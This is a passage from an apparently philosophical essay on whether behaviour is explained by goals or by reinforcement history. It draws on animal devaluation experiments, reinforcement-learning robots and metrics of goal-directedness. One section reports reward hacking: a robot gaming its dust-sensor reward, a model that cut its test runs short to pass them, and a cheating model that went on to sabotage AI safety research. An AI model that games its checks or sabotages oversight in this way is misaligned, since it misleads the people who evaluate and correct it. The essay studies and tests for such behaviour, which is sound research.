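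History does matter to whether a purposive law can predict what an animal will do, which Bennett admitted he had overlooked in his earlier work. Suppose an animal has got food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, and can now get it only by digging. If its past successes were coincidences, they give us no reason to expect it to dig. Bennett thought we are entitled to expect digging if the animal's ancestors survived because they had mechanisms that got them food, or if the animal learns from experience what brings food. Without such a background, a purposive law could fit every past case and still be useless for prediction.

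The robot does learn, and it was rewarded for reaching the charger. But the charger never moved during training, so seeking the charger and simply going right earned the same reward. The training history therefore gives good reason to expect the robot to reach a charger at cell 9, but very little reason to expect it to turn left.

### Whether the explanations compete

Risjord (1999), in *No Strings Attached*, argued that explaining a custom by a benefit nobody noticed only appears to discredit the participants' own reasons for it. He treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has a topic (the robot goes right), a foil with which we contrast it (instead of going left), and a criterion for what counts as a relevant answer. Two explanations conflict if their questions have incompatible presuppositions or if the typical answers to those questions are incompatible. Risjord held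 that a functional and an intentional explanation can share their topic and foil and still avoid both kinds of conflict.

This seems right for the robot. "Why does it go right instead of left?" can be a question about what strengthened the habit or about what the robot is trying to reach. "Going right got it charged" answers the first question, and "it is on its way to the charger" answers the second. Both answers can be true of the same move. If the robot always goes right, the second question has no true answer, because it falsely presupposes that the robot is trying to reach something, but the first question still has one.

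The two kinds of explanation are compatible, but that doesn't mean both are true in every case, so each explanation needs its own evidence. The villagers in the earlier example may dance because they hope for rain even if the dance does nothing to hold the village together.

Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, makes a related proposal about explanations of single actions. Some philosophers explain actions by beliefs and desires, and others do not. Butterfill thinks they are describing two models of explanation, neither of which fits every case, though most readers take them to be offering rival accounts of one thing. If Butterfill is right, the tester should ask which model fits this robot before asking which answer is correct.

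### Whether there is a fact to verify

In the tests so far, we have treated "the robot is trying to reach the charger" as simply true or false. Dennett's work raises the question of what would make it true. He distinguished three strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. We take the *physical stance* when we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We take the *design stance* when we assume that it will work as designed, as most of us do with an alarm clock. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

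Dennett claimed that any system whose behaviour this third strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs and desires. He considered the objection that the strategy also perfectly predicts the behaviour of the lectern he was speaking from, if we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so we learned nothing new from the prediction. By the same standard, the moves that suggested a purposive account of the robot do not count as support for it.

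Dennett argued that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires capture something that a complete physical prediction can miss. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from the particles involved. They could still fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares and had the same effect on the market. Observers are free to choose whether to predict behaviour from beliefs and desires, he argued, but how well that strategy works is an objective matter.

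In 1991 he made the idea of a pattern more exact by proposing that a pattern really exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose the tester records 1,000 of the robot's first moves, with the charger on the left in half of them. Listing the moves as left or right takes 1,000 bits, one per move. She could instead send the sentence "it moves towards the charger" and a list of exceptions. The sentence takes 224 bits at 8 bits a character, and if the robot slips 10% of the time, an efficient code needs about 470 bits for the exceptions. The total is about 700 bits, so the pattern is real even though it is noisy. With a slip rate of 50%, the exceptions alone would take about 1,000 bits, so this description would be no shorter than the full list and there would be no real pattern.

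This definition allows two different patterns to be real in the same data. Dennett imagined two people who bet on what a woman will do. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but not in detail, and each allows for some errors. When they disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, each wins some of the bets, and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett thought there might then be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs.

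He may be right that such a tie between interpretations could last forever, but that is no reason to declare one early. He noted that a simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, very few other interpretations would fit. The tester can likewise reduce the number of ties by giving the robot more to do.

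Realists think that a good fit is not enough. According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we find in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Sayre-McCord objected that without some requirement about what is inside, it is too easy to have beliefs. We could say that rocks want to make people happy and believe that the best way is to lie still and let others push them around. Dennett's answer to the lectern example also answers this one. It works less well against another of Sayre-McCord's examples, in which somebody on a roof uses magnets to move a man made of tin foil. The man is completely hollow, but treating him as an agent might predict his behaviour very well, however complicated it is.

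Sayre-McCord concluded that something has beliefs and desires only if it has an internal system of representation that records how the world is and guides its behaviour. A supporter of Dennett could reply that wider tests would also show that the tin man lacks them. If a wall blocks the view from the roof, he walks into obstacles that are right in front of him. The pattern in his behaviour was real, but it belonged to him and his operator together. This reply works because a tester can block the route by which the tin man gets his information. It wouldn't work for a robot containing a huge table that listed the correct move for every situation anyone will ever test.

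For an ordinary robot, realists can propose an experiment. Suppose an engineer finds a number in its circuits that matches the charger's position, and changes it from 9 to 1 while the charger stays at 9. If the robot turns left, the number guides its behaviour as well as recording the charger's position, which is what Sayre-McCord asked for. Behavioural evidence is still needed to identify what kind of state the number is. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that an agent may *accept* something for practical purposes without believing it. Acceptance varies with the stakes and belief responds to evidence, so an observer has to change the stakes and the evidence separately to distinguish acceptance from belief.

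Others doubt that either approach can be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that no single level of detail is the right one for describing a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. This is a good reason to state the goal precisely, but it doesn't make the result a matter of opinion. Once the tester has written down the law, the arrangements and the slip rate, anyone can check whether the robot's moves fit.

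How much then remains in dispute depends on the theory of belief. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), some philosophical theories would credit even a simple reinforcement learner with beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) more cautiously treats the usefulness of describing a system as an agent as good evidence that it is one. According to Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system "quasi-believes" whatever an interpreter like Dennett would say it believes, and leaves open whether this is real belief. In these terms, a robot that turns left for a visible charger and right for a hidden one quasi-wants to charge, and a realist who has not yet looked inside the robot can agree.

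## Learned behaviour: reinforced in the past or chosen for its outcome

A rat in a Skinner box gets food when it presses a bar, and over the next hour it presses more often. We can explain this functionally, by saying that the rat presses because pressing brought food, or purposively, by saying that it presses in order to get food. In a trained animal, the same history seems to support both explanations, because the effect that strengthened the act is also the one the animal would be aiming for.

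Psychologists call this kind of learning *operant conditioning*. A *reinforcer* is a consequence that makes the act that led to it more likely. In *respondent* conditioning, the kind Pavlov studied, a dog learns to salivate at a signal that comes before food, whether or not salivating brings any reward.

### The dispute over operant conditioning

Charles Taylor treated all behaviourist psychology as mechanistic. According to *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory* (Rottschaefer, 1982), the philosopher Jon Ringen replied in 1976 that this was true only of respondent conditioning, which explains behaviour by what comes before it, while operant conditioning explains behaviour by its consequences. Ringen thought operant conditioning fitted Larry Wright's formula for goal-directed behaviour, since pressing a lever tends to bring food and occurs because it tends to bring food.

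In *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, Porpora (1980) defended Taylor. One of his objections was that a rat's lever press depends on what earlier presses produced, not on what this press will produce. If someone disconnects the food dispenser at noon, the rat's first press after noon is as likely as if the dispenser still worked.

Rottschaefer thought this objection was wrong about what operant laws explain. They explain changes in the rate of pressing over a period, and these changes depend partly on what happens during that period. Suppose the rat presses 30 times a minute at noon and 5 times a minute at 12:30. To explain the drop, we have to mention that the presses after noon brought no reward. Rottschaefer called explanations of this kind weakly teleological.

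This is correct about rates, but it doesn't answer Porpora. Each press in that half hour depends only on the results of earlier presses, even if we count presses per minute. The effects of pressing change the rate after a delay, much as natural selection changes the traits of a population. So operant laws seem to be functional laws, and nothing in them implies that the rat will do whatever is required to get food.

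Ringen replied to Porpora in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (1985). He argued that certain cases are counterexamples to Porpora's analysis, and that Wright's formula handles them easily because of an ambiguity Porpora had complained about. But he also acknowledged that common sense handles those cases by connecting goals with beliefs and desires, which might count against his own earlier claim. In *Adaptation, teleology, and selection by consequences* (1993), Ringen later put reinforcement and natural selection in a third class, selection processes, which are neither mechanistic nor teleological. Skinner had already described selection as a separate kind of cause in *Selection by Consequences* (1981). He thought it occurs only in living things and the machines they make.

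The dispute left the meaning of "teleological" unsettled but produced a more useful criterion, which Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, quotes from Ringen: teleological principles let us predict how a system will respond to *new* circumstances. Selection alone doesn't support such predictions, because it can only keep a good variant once one has appeared. Dennett replied that no system, human or otherwise, fully meets this standard, and concluded that systems differ only in degree. Some engineers, for example, adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them, while others see at once what a new problem requires. Even if he is right, an experimenter can still change one thing in a rat's situation and see whether its behaviour changes before any new reinforcement.

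### Outcome devaluation

The standard experiment is the *outcome devaluation* test. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, spoils the food for the rat somewhere else, and then returns the rat to the lever with the dispenser disconnected. The rat has never pressed the lever and got bad food, so its history of reinforcement at the lever is unchanged. If pressing depends only on that history, the rat should press as much as a rat whose food is still good. If it presses for the sake of the food, it should press less.

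The dispenser has to stay off during the test. Otherwise the first few pieces of bad food would weaken the pressing directly, and both explanations would imply a drop.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and a second food that did not depend on pressing. Then, with no lever present, they made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. Both groups became ill, so illness alone couldn't explain a difference between them. In a later test without food, the rats that had become averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

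In 1982 Adams reported that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned food with 500 presses went on pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a *habit*. (This sense of "goal-directed" is narrower than the one that covers thermostats, and Okasha notes that whether animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour is a separate debate.) The functional explanation holds for both groups, since food strengthened the pressing in both, but only the first group's behaviour gives any support to the purposive explanation.

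A rat may keep pressing because it does not dislike the food enough, so the experimenter has to check that the devaluation worked. *Stimulus control of habits* describes one way to do this. The experimenters gave some rats lithium chloride, which causes nausea, in connection with sucrose pellets, and gave the others a harmless salt solution. The first group came to eat fewer pellets. In the test without pellets, both groups still pressed the lever they had learned to press for each signal, and to a similar extent. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less, which shows that they did dislike the pellets but that their dislike had not affected the habit until then.

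The rat may also not know that the food has lost its value. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The reduced hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when less hungry. When a prediction fails, defenders of a purposive law often say that the animal lacked the relevant information, and here the experimenters could test that claim by supplying it.

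### Overtraining in people

People also form habits, and in a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, extended training seemed to have the same effect on them. People learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one until they no longer wanted it. The 16 people who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while the 15 who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to produce such an effect, two of them with Tricomi's own task. In another of the experiments, 74 students learned to avoid an electric shock to the left or right wrist by pressing a pedal on that side. One group had two training trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there.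 Someone acting for the outcome should stop pressing that pedal, while someone acting from habit should go on. The longer training did not make the students more likely to go on. Judging by the size of Tricomi's effect, 16 people would have been enough to have an 80% chance of finding it, and de Wit and colleagues planned for at least 24 in each group.

Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's study also found that the length of training made no difference. But most people in both groups had not cut back on the unwanted snack, so the researchers suggested that one day of training on the task is enough to produce a habit.

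Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, thought it more likely that the snack had not really lost its value. Someone who is full may still press to get food to take home, out of boredom, or to please the experimenter with a high score. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Of 107 people, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The length of training again made no difference, but now most people pressed less for the outcome that cost them money. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the two earlier data sets and found that habit-like pressing there, too, depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

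This is good evidence against the idea that most people in those studies had formed a habit in a day. It is weaker evidence that long training has no effect, because the study had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about medium size but a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, and three days is short compared with years of driving the same road to work. But a different kind of test gave the same result. In the three experiments of *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of training slowed their pressing as much as people with less training.

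Habits do appear when people have to answer very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same participants gave the old, trained response under time pressure and the appropriate one when they had longer to prepare. A person can therefore have a habit and still pass the devaluation test. Failing the test does not prove that someone is acting from habit either, since *Kicking the habit* (2018) found that people whose behaviour looked habitual often knew about the outcomes and could have been acting on that knowledge.

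### Two artificial learners

With artificial learners, we can look at what the system has stored instead of inferring it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes both kinds of learner used here. One kind, which includes Q-learning, stores a number for the worth of each act in each situation. The other, which includes R-Max, stores a model of where each act leads and how much reward is found there, and uses it to compute the worth of an act when it has to choose.

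"Worth" means all the reward that can be expected to follow an act, including later reward. The philosopher Julia Haas gives the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans may not be rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction (the numbers are invented). Going left takes it to a blue room with a charger that gives a reward of 10. Going right takes it to a green room with a charger that gives 6. The trip itself earns nothing. Whenever the stored-value robot takes a step, it changes the worth of that step by a tenth of this error:

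reward received + worth of the best act in the new place − old worth of the step

The reward at the blue charger first raises the value of plugging in there. On later trips, this higher value raises the value of turning left at the junction. After long training, turning left has a value of 10 and turning right a value of 6. A second robot, which has a model, computes the same two values from its records. Both robots turn left every time, so no one could tell them apart by watching.

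Now the tester carries each robot straight to the blue room, where the charger no longer works, so plugging in earns 0. She repeats this until both robots have learned this new result. Then she puts them back at the junction.

| | Robot with stored values | Robot with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of left and right after training | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| Worth of left and right after the blue charger is spoiled | 10 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
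| First turn in the test | left | right |

The stored-value robot has learned that plugging in is worthless in the blue room, but it has not turned left since then, so its stored value for turning left is unchanged. The robot with a model predicts that turning left leads to the blue room, where the reward is 0, so it turns right on its first attempt.

The tester should count only the first turn. When the stored-value robot reaches the blue room, it starts to correct the number for turning left even without a reward signal, because the correction also uses the blue room's worth. The number falls by a tenth on each trip, from 10 to 5.90 after five trips. It is then below 6, and the robot goes right. Someone who recorded only the average of fifty turns might think both robots had passed.

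Porpora also claims that the principle of operant conditioning tacitly assumes a capacity for purpose, and that once we admit this capacity we no longer need the principle. This may be true of some animals, but if it is meant to cover everything that learns from reinforcement, the stored-value robot is a counterexample. It learns a two-step route to a charger without any record of where turning left leads.

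A stored-value robot can still pass the test if its training prepared it. Suppose a display at the junction shows whether the blue charger works, and the charger was broken on half the days of training. The robot then stores one value for turning left when the display shows "working" and another for when it shows "broken". When the charger breaks again, the robot turns right at once, without looking ahead. To detect that it is using stored values, the tester has to spoil the outcome in a way that training did not include, for example by leaving the display on "working" while the robot learns in the blue room that the charger is dead. Such a change can be hard to find for a system trained on a vast range of situations.

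### Which learners are agents

A robot that fails the devaluation test may still be an agent. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. On this theory, an internal state of the system must be correlated with a feature of its surroundings, and the system must learn to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because eating them is rewarded, this state comes to cause pecking.

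Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions make an image classifier an agent. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category, and a procedure then uses the correct label to adjust its connections. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to be correlated with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation it comes to cause the answer "panda". So AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't appear to pursue anything. Having the function of classifying pictures isn't enough to make it an agent, since hearts have functions too and aren't agents.

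According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to what its answers lead to. Its training is *supervised*, meaning that the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward and information about its current situation, which its own act helped to produce. To do well, it has to learn acts that bring reward later. Butlin therefore proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that uses information about how outputs change later inputs and that works to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode.

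| System | Agent, for Butlin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | It has not learned |
| Robot with a hand-written route through a maze | No | Its moves are useful, but it has not learned them |
| Learner that picks among slot machines | Generally not | Its choice does not change the situation it faces next |
| Robot with stored values | Yes | Credit for reward passes back to earlier acts |
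| The same robot after its training has stopped | Yes | Its acts still result from that training |
| Network trained on labelled examples to copy that robot | No | Its own training ignored what the acts led to |
| Language model trained only to predict the next word | No | Its outputs in training did not affect its inputs |

Agency in Butlin's sense depends on history, as Ruth Millikan's proper functions do, and the evidence for it is the training record. The copy in the table may make the same move as the original in every situation, so no test of their moves will distinguish them.

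An engineer could treat "turn left and plug in" as a single act. The robot's choice at the junction would then be like choosing between two slot machines, and Butlin would generally not count the robot as an agent, although it would go to the same charger and earn the same reward. He can reply that he classifies systems by how they learn, not by what they achieve. But then whether a robot counts as an agent can depend on how finely an engineer divides up its route, which seems too minor a difference to decide the question.

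The implications of Butlin's account for language models have changed since 2022. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train these models on multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program, where each step changes what the model reads next. A model trained this way seems to meet Butlin's conditions, whereas one trained only to predict text does not.

On Butlin's account, both robots at the junction are agents and have goals, because their acts can succeed or fail at increasing reward. He says he isn't describing goal-directed behaviour as opposed to habit. The devaluation test marks a further difference, which he takes up in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), arguing that a system that searches forward through a model may reasonably be said to act for reasons. The robot that turned right did so because of what it had recorded about the blue room, while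 the other robot turned left without using any such record.

### The designer's function and the function from training

Training preserves whatever leads to good feedback and changes the rest, so it can give a part or habit a function much as natural selection does. Artefacts also get functions from their designers. The two kinds of function differ when the reward doesn't measure exactly what the designer wanted.

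Suppose an engineer wants a robot to clean a floor and rewards it for every minute in which its dust sensor reads zero. The robot learns to park with the sensor pressed against a clean wall. This habit has the function of keeping the reading at zero, because that effect reinforced it during training. The robot as a whole has the function of cleaning, which comes from the engineer's plans, so it is malfunctioning by the engineer's standard even though it is working perfectly by the standard set in training.

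The two claims need different evidence. We can find out what the robot is for by reading the specification or asking the engineer. Only the claim about why it parks by the wall is a functional law about the habit, and to test it we have to look at the training. The best test is to train new copies without the reward for a zero reading. The engineer's intention explains why that reward was there, but not the parking, which she never intended.

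Whether the parking counts as an error depends on which standard we apply. Dennett makes a similar point about the coin detector in a vending machine. Nothing inside the detector determines which rejections are mistakes, and we can call some of them mistakes only because of what the machine's users want it to do. Enç and Adams (1992), in *Functions and Goal Directedness*, hold more generally that the explanatory importance of having a function lies in how we classify what we are explaining, and that it is not an extra cause in the system. For example, we can ask about the same ten minutes by the wall either why the agent parks there or why it fails to clean.

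### Whether reward is the goal

A system trained by reward doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. Sutton and Barto's textbook states the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. As a claim about how to set problems for a learner, this requires only that a designer can express what she wants as a number, so it doesn't imply that a system trained with that number will pursue it.

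The AI researcher Alex Turner disputed that inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that the main effect of reward is to change an agent, by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reinforce a network whenever it puts trash in a bin. The network is probably processing information about the trash and the bin at that point, not about the button, so the reward strengthens those computations. Turner did not rule out a reward-seeking agent. If a network already acts in order to get the button pressed, the same training will strengthen the computations behind that behaviour instead.

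How far Turner is right about a particular learner depends on how it chooses its actions. Both robots at the junction compare expected rewards before they move, because their designer built them to. The robot on the row of nine cells has only probabilities of going left or right, and it need not represent reward.

If a robot can learn about both the charger and the reward, the tester can devalue each one separately. She lets the robot learn, away from its usual route, either that the charger no longer works or that the reward is no longer given, and then records its first trip afterwards.

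| What has stopped | Seeks the charge | Seeks the reward | Goes from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charger is dead, but arriving still earns reward | stays away | goes | goes |
| The charger works, but arriving earns no reward | goes | stays away | goes |

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that, during training on programming tasks, learned to get past the tests without solving the problem. One of its tricks was to end the program before all the tests had run, and it sometimes stated this plan openly in its written reasoning. That counts against the view that it was only trying to write working programs. Such a model looks like a reward seeker, but passing the tests and earning the reward always went together in that training, so it may have been pursuing either of them, or may have learned a set of tricks that it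 used wherever they fitted.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that reward alone does not determine what a model comes to pursue. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other settings, such as by sabotaging research on AI safety. They then repeated the training but told the model that such cheating was acceptable. This model cheated just as readily but misbehaved far less elsewhere. Both models had earned the same reward by cheating in the same ways, so it is hard to see why they later behaved so differently if each had simply acquired reward as its goal.

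A tester could try devaluation on such a model by telling it that the automatic tests no longer count and that a programmer will read the code instead. If the model still ends the program early, that is evidence of a habit, provided it believed the tester. It may not have, because it may have encountered many false statements about how its work would be graded. The tester therefore needs to check how far the model believed the change, just as the students in the shock experiment had to rate how sure they were that the disconnected electrode was harmless. If the model stops cheating, it may have been pursuing the score, but it may also have taken the tester's remark as a request for honest work.

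## Measuring goal pursuit from an artificial agent's behaviour

Devaluation tests one suspected goal at a time, and someone has to work out how to spoil each one. Since 2018, several groups of AI researchers have proposed more general procedures, which start from a system's behaviour and produce a probability, a diagram or a score. Most of these procedures state the suspected goal as a *utility function*, which ranks outcomes by giving each a number. For the robot on the row of nine cells, the utility function could assign +1 to reaching the charger and −1 to anything else.

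### A rule or a goal

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared describing a system as a *device*, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an *agent*, which does whatever best serves some utility function, apart from occasional slips. Following Dennett, they chose between the descriptions by how well each predicts the system's behaviour. They started with equal probabilities for the two descriptions and updated them using Bayes' rule after watching the system move.

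The test system moved up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device rule set the next move based on the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. Each agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. Under either description, the probability of a path is an average over all the hypotheses in that description. The device description therefore gives a path a higher probability if the system keeps reacting the same way to the same few situations, and a lower one if each new situation needs its own entry in the rule.

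| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The indirect path favours the agent description more strongly than the direct path does because that balloon was hard to reach. The last row is less meaningful because neither description predicts random moves well, but the method assumes that one of them is true and so must favour one.

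The result also depends on which agents are on the list. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If each agent had to keep a single goal, this path favoured the device description by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals on the way, it favoured the agent description by hundreds of trillions to 1.

The list of devices matters just as much, as applying their formulas to the robot shows. Suppose the robot makes ten runs, five with the charger at each end, and its first move is always towards the charger. If it seeks the charger and every slip rate is equally likely beforehand, ten correct moves have a probability of 1/11. If the device rules cannot refer to the charger, these five left and five right moves have a probability of 1/2,772 under those rules, which favours the agent description by 252 to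 1. If the rules can refer to the charger's side, the probability is 1/36 and the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence and call the probability subjective. Anyone who uses the same two lists will get the same odds, so the probability isn't arbitrary, but it means little to a reader who doesn't know what was on the lists. If the devices include every rule a computer could follow, one of them is "work out the best route to the charger and take it", and the agent description can then never become much more probable than the device description.

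### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They object to the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only actual behaviour, because a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as something that is trying to. Under their definition the rock is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

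The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the tester changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these two probabilities swap and left becomes the better choice. If the mouse switches to the left after enough trials to learn about the change, it was choosing its direction because of where that direction led.

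A further experiment tests whether the mouse wants to be on a particular square for its own sake. The tester makes the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up, and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Propping open the door at cell 7 tested the robot's detour in a similar way. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into an algorithm that produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent.

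The method can reveal influence that is easy to miss. Suppose a recommender system chooses the articles that a model of the user predicts will get the most clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers built the model from past clicks, a change in how people react to articles would change the model and therefore the recommendations. By their criterion, the system then influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although earlier work had suggested that such a system would have no incentive to change them.

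Whether something counts as an agent depends on how much of its history the tester includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning system as an agent while it is training, but generally not the finished policy. Butlin counts a robot as an agent even after its training has stopped. The two accounts agree on how such a robot behaves and differ only on whether an agent must still be able to adapt.

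A finished policy may pass the test if it can detect the change. For example, a language model told in its instructions that "left" and "right" have been swapped can swap its commands without further training. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses a different criterion, which doesn't depend on how a system was made. A system meets it if we can consistently interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem it is solving, so applying the criterion requires more than a record of behaviour.

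Kenton and colleagues proved that their algorithm draws the correct diagram, but only if every agent responds optimally to every change. If a real mouse fails to adapt, the tester has to check the same possible explanations for the failure as when testing any purposive law. The method also gives the wrong diagram when a human and a robot assistant share a goal, because it treats them as a single agent. If the tester leaves the real goal out of her list of variables, the algorithm will label one of that goal's causes as the goal.

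### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the answer to the question of how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random:

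MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | o) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here D is a choice the system makes, o is what it observes at that point, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all its choices, and E is the average over what the system actually does. π′ is a model policy that we use to predict the choices.

MacDermott and colleagues use a range of model policies so that imperfect agents can also count as having goals. For each average utility the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In a single choice, this policy picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is 0, it picks every option with equal probability. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best option, and if β is negative, it is most likely to pick the worst.

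Suppose the robot's charger is equally likely to be at either end, and the robot's first move is towards it 90% of the time. We count a correct move as +1 and a wrong one as −1.

1. The model policy goes the right way with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). It predicts the robot best when this equals 0.9, which makes β = ln 3, or about 1.10.
2. The average logarithm of its predictions, in base 2, is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.137 − 0.332 = −0.469.
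3. A random prediction gives log₂ 0.5 = −1.
4. The score is −0.469 − (−1) = 0.531, or about 0.53 bits.

A robot that always goes the right way scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues report a score of 0.19 for a mouse that is right 80% of the time. They use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.69 in their units. The calculation above gives 0.28 bits for their mouse, which converts to the same 0.19.

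This is almost the same calculation as the one for Dennett's real patterns, except that the length of his description included the sentence that states the goal, while MEG makes no deduction for a complicated utility function.

A robot that goes *away* from the charger 90% of the time also scores 0.53. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either, and they mention that the score could be given a minus sign in such cases. Anyone who reads a high score as evidence that a system is trying to achieve the goal should first check whether the system tends to achieve it or to fail.

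One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent has to get past a cliff while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When 10% of the agent's moves were random, it scored 2.4 (in natural logarithms) for the reward in that environment. At 50% it scored 0.2, and at 70% almost zero. Another experiment made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 for a goal of one square to 16.8 for three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it, because many other policies would have reached it too.

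If the tester has no particular goal to test, a neural network can search for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. When 10% of moves were random, this search raised the score from 2.4 to 26.1, so some other utility function predicted the agent's behaviour far better than the environment's own reward did. *The Veto Variable* (2026) rightly concludes from the measure's definition that a high score shows that the behaviour is close to maximising some utility function, but not that this function is the agent's own.

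The score can't distinguish means from ends either. The robot can affect whether it gets charged only through where it stops. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in such a case the robot scores at least as high for some utility function over stopping places as it does for charging. To find out which goal the robot is pursuing, the tester would have to make stopping at cell 9 useless for charging, as in the experiment with the mouse and the ice.

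The search for a utility function also needs limits, because any system without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the system's own actions out of the outcomes, and note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful.

### Ability and effort in language models

A system may get a low score because it isn't able to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They compare a model's results on a task with the results it could have had by making full use of its abilities:

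goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

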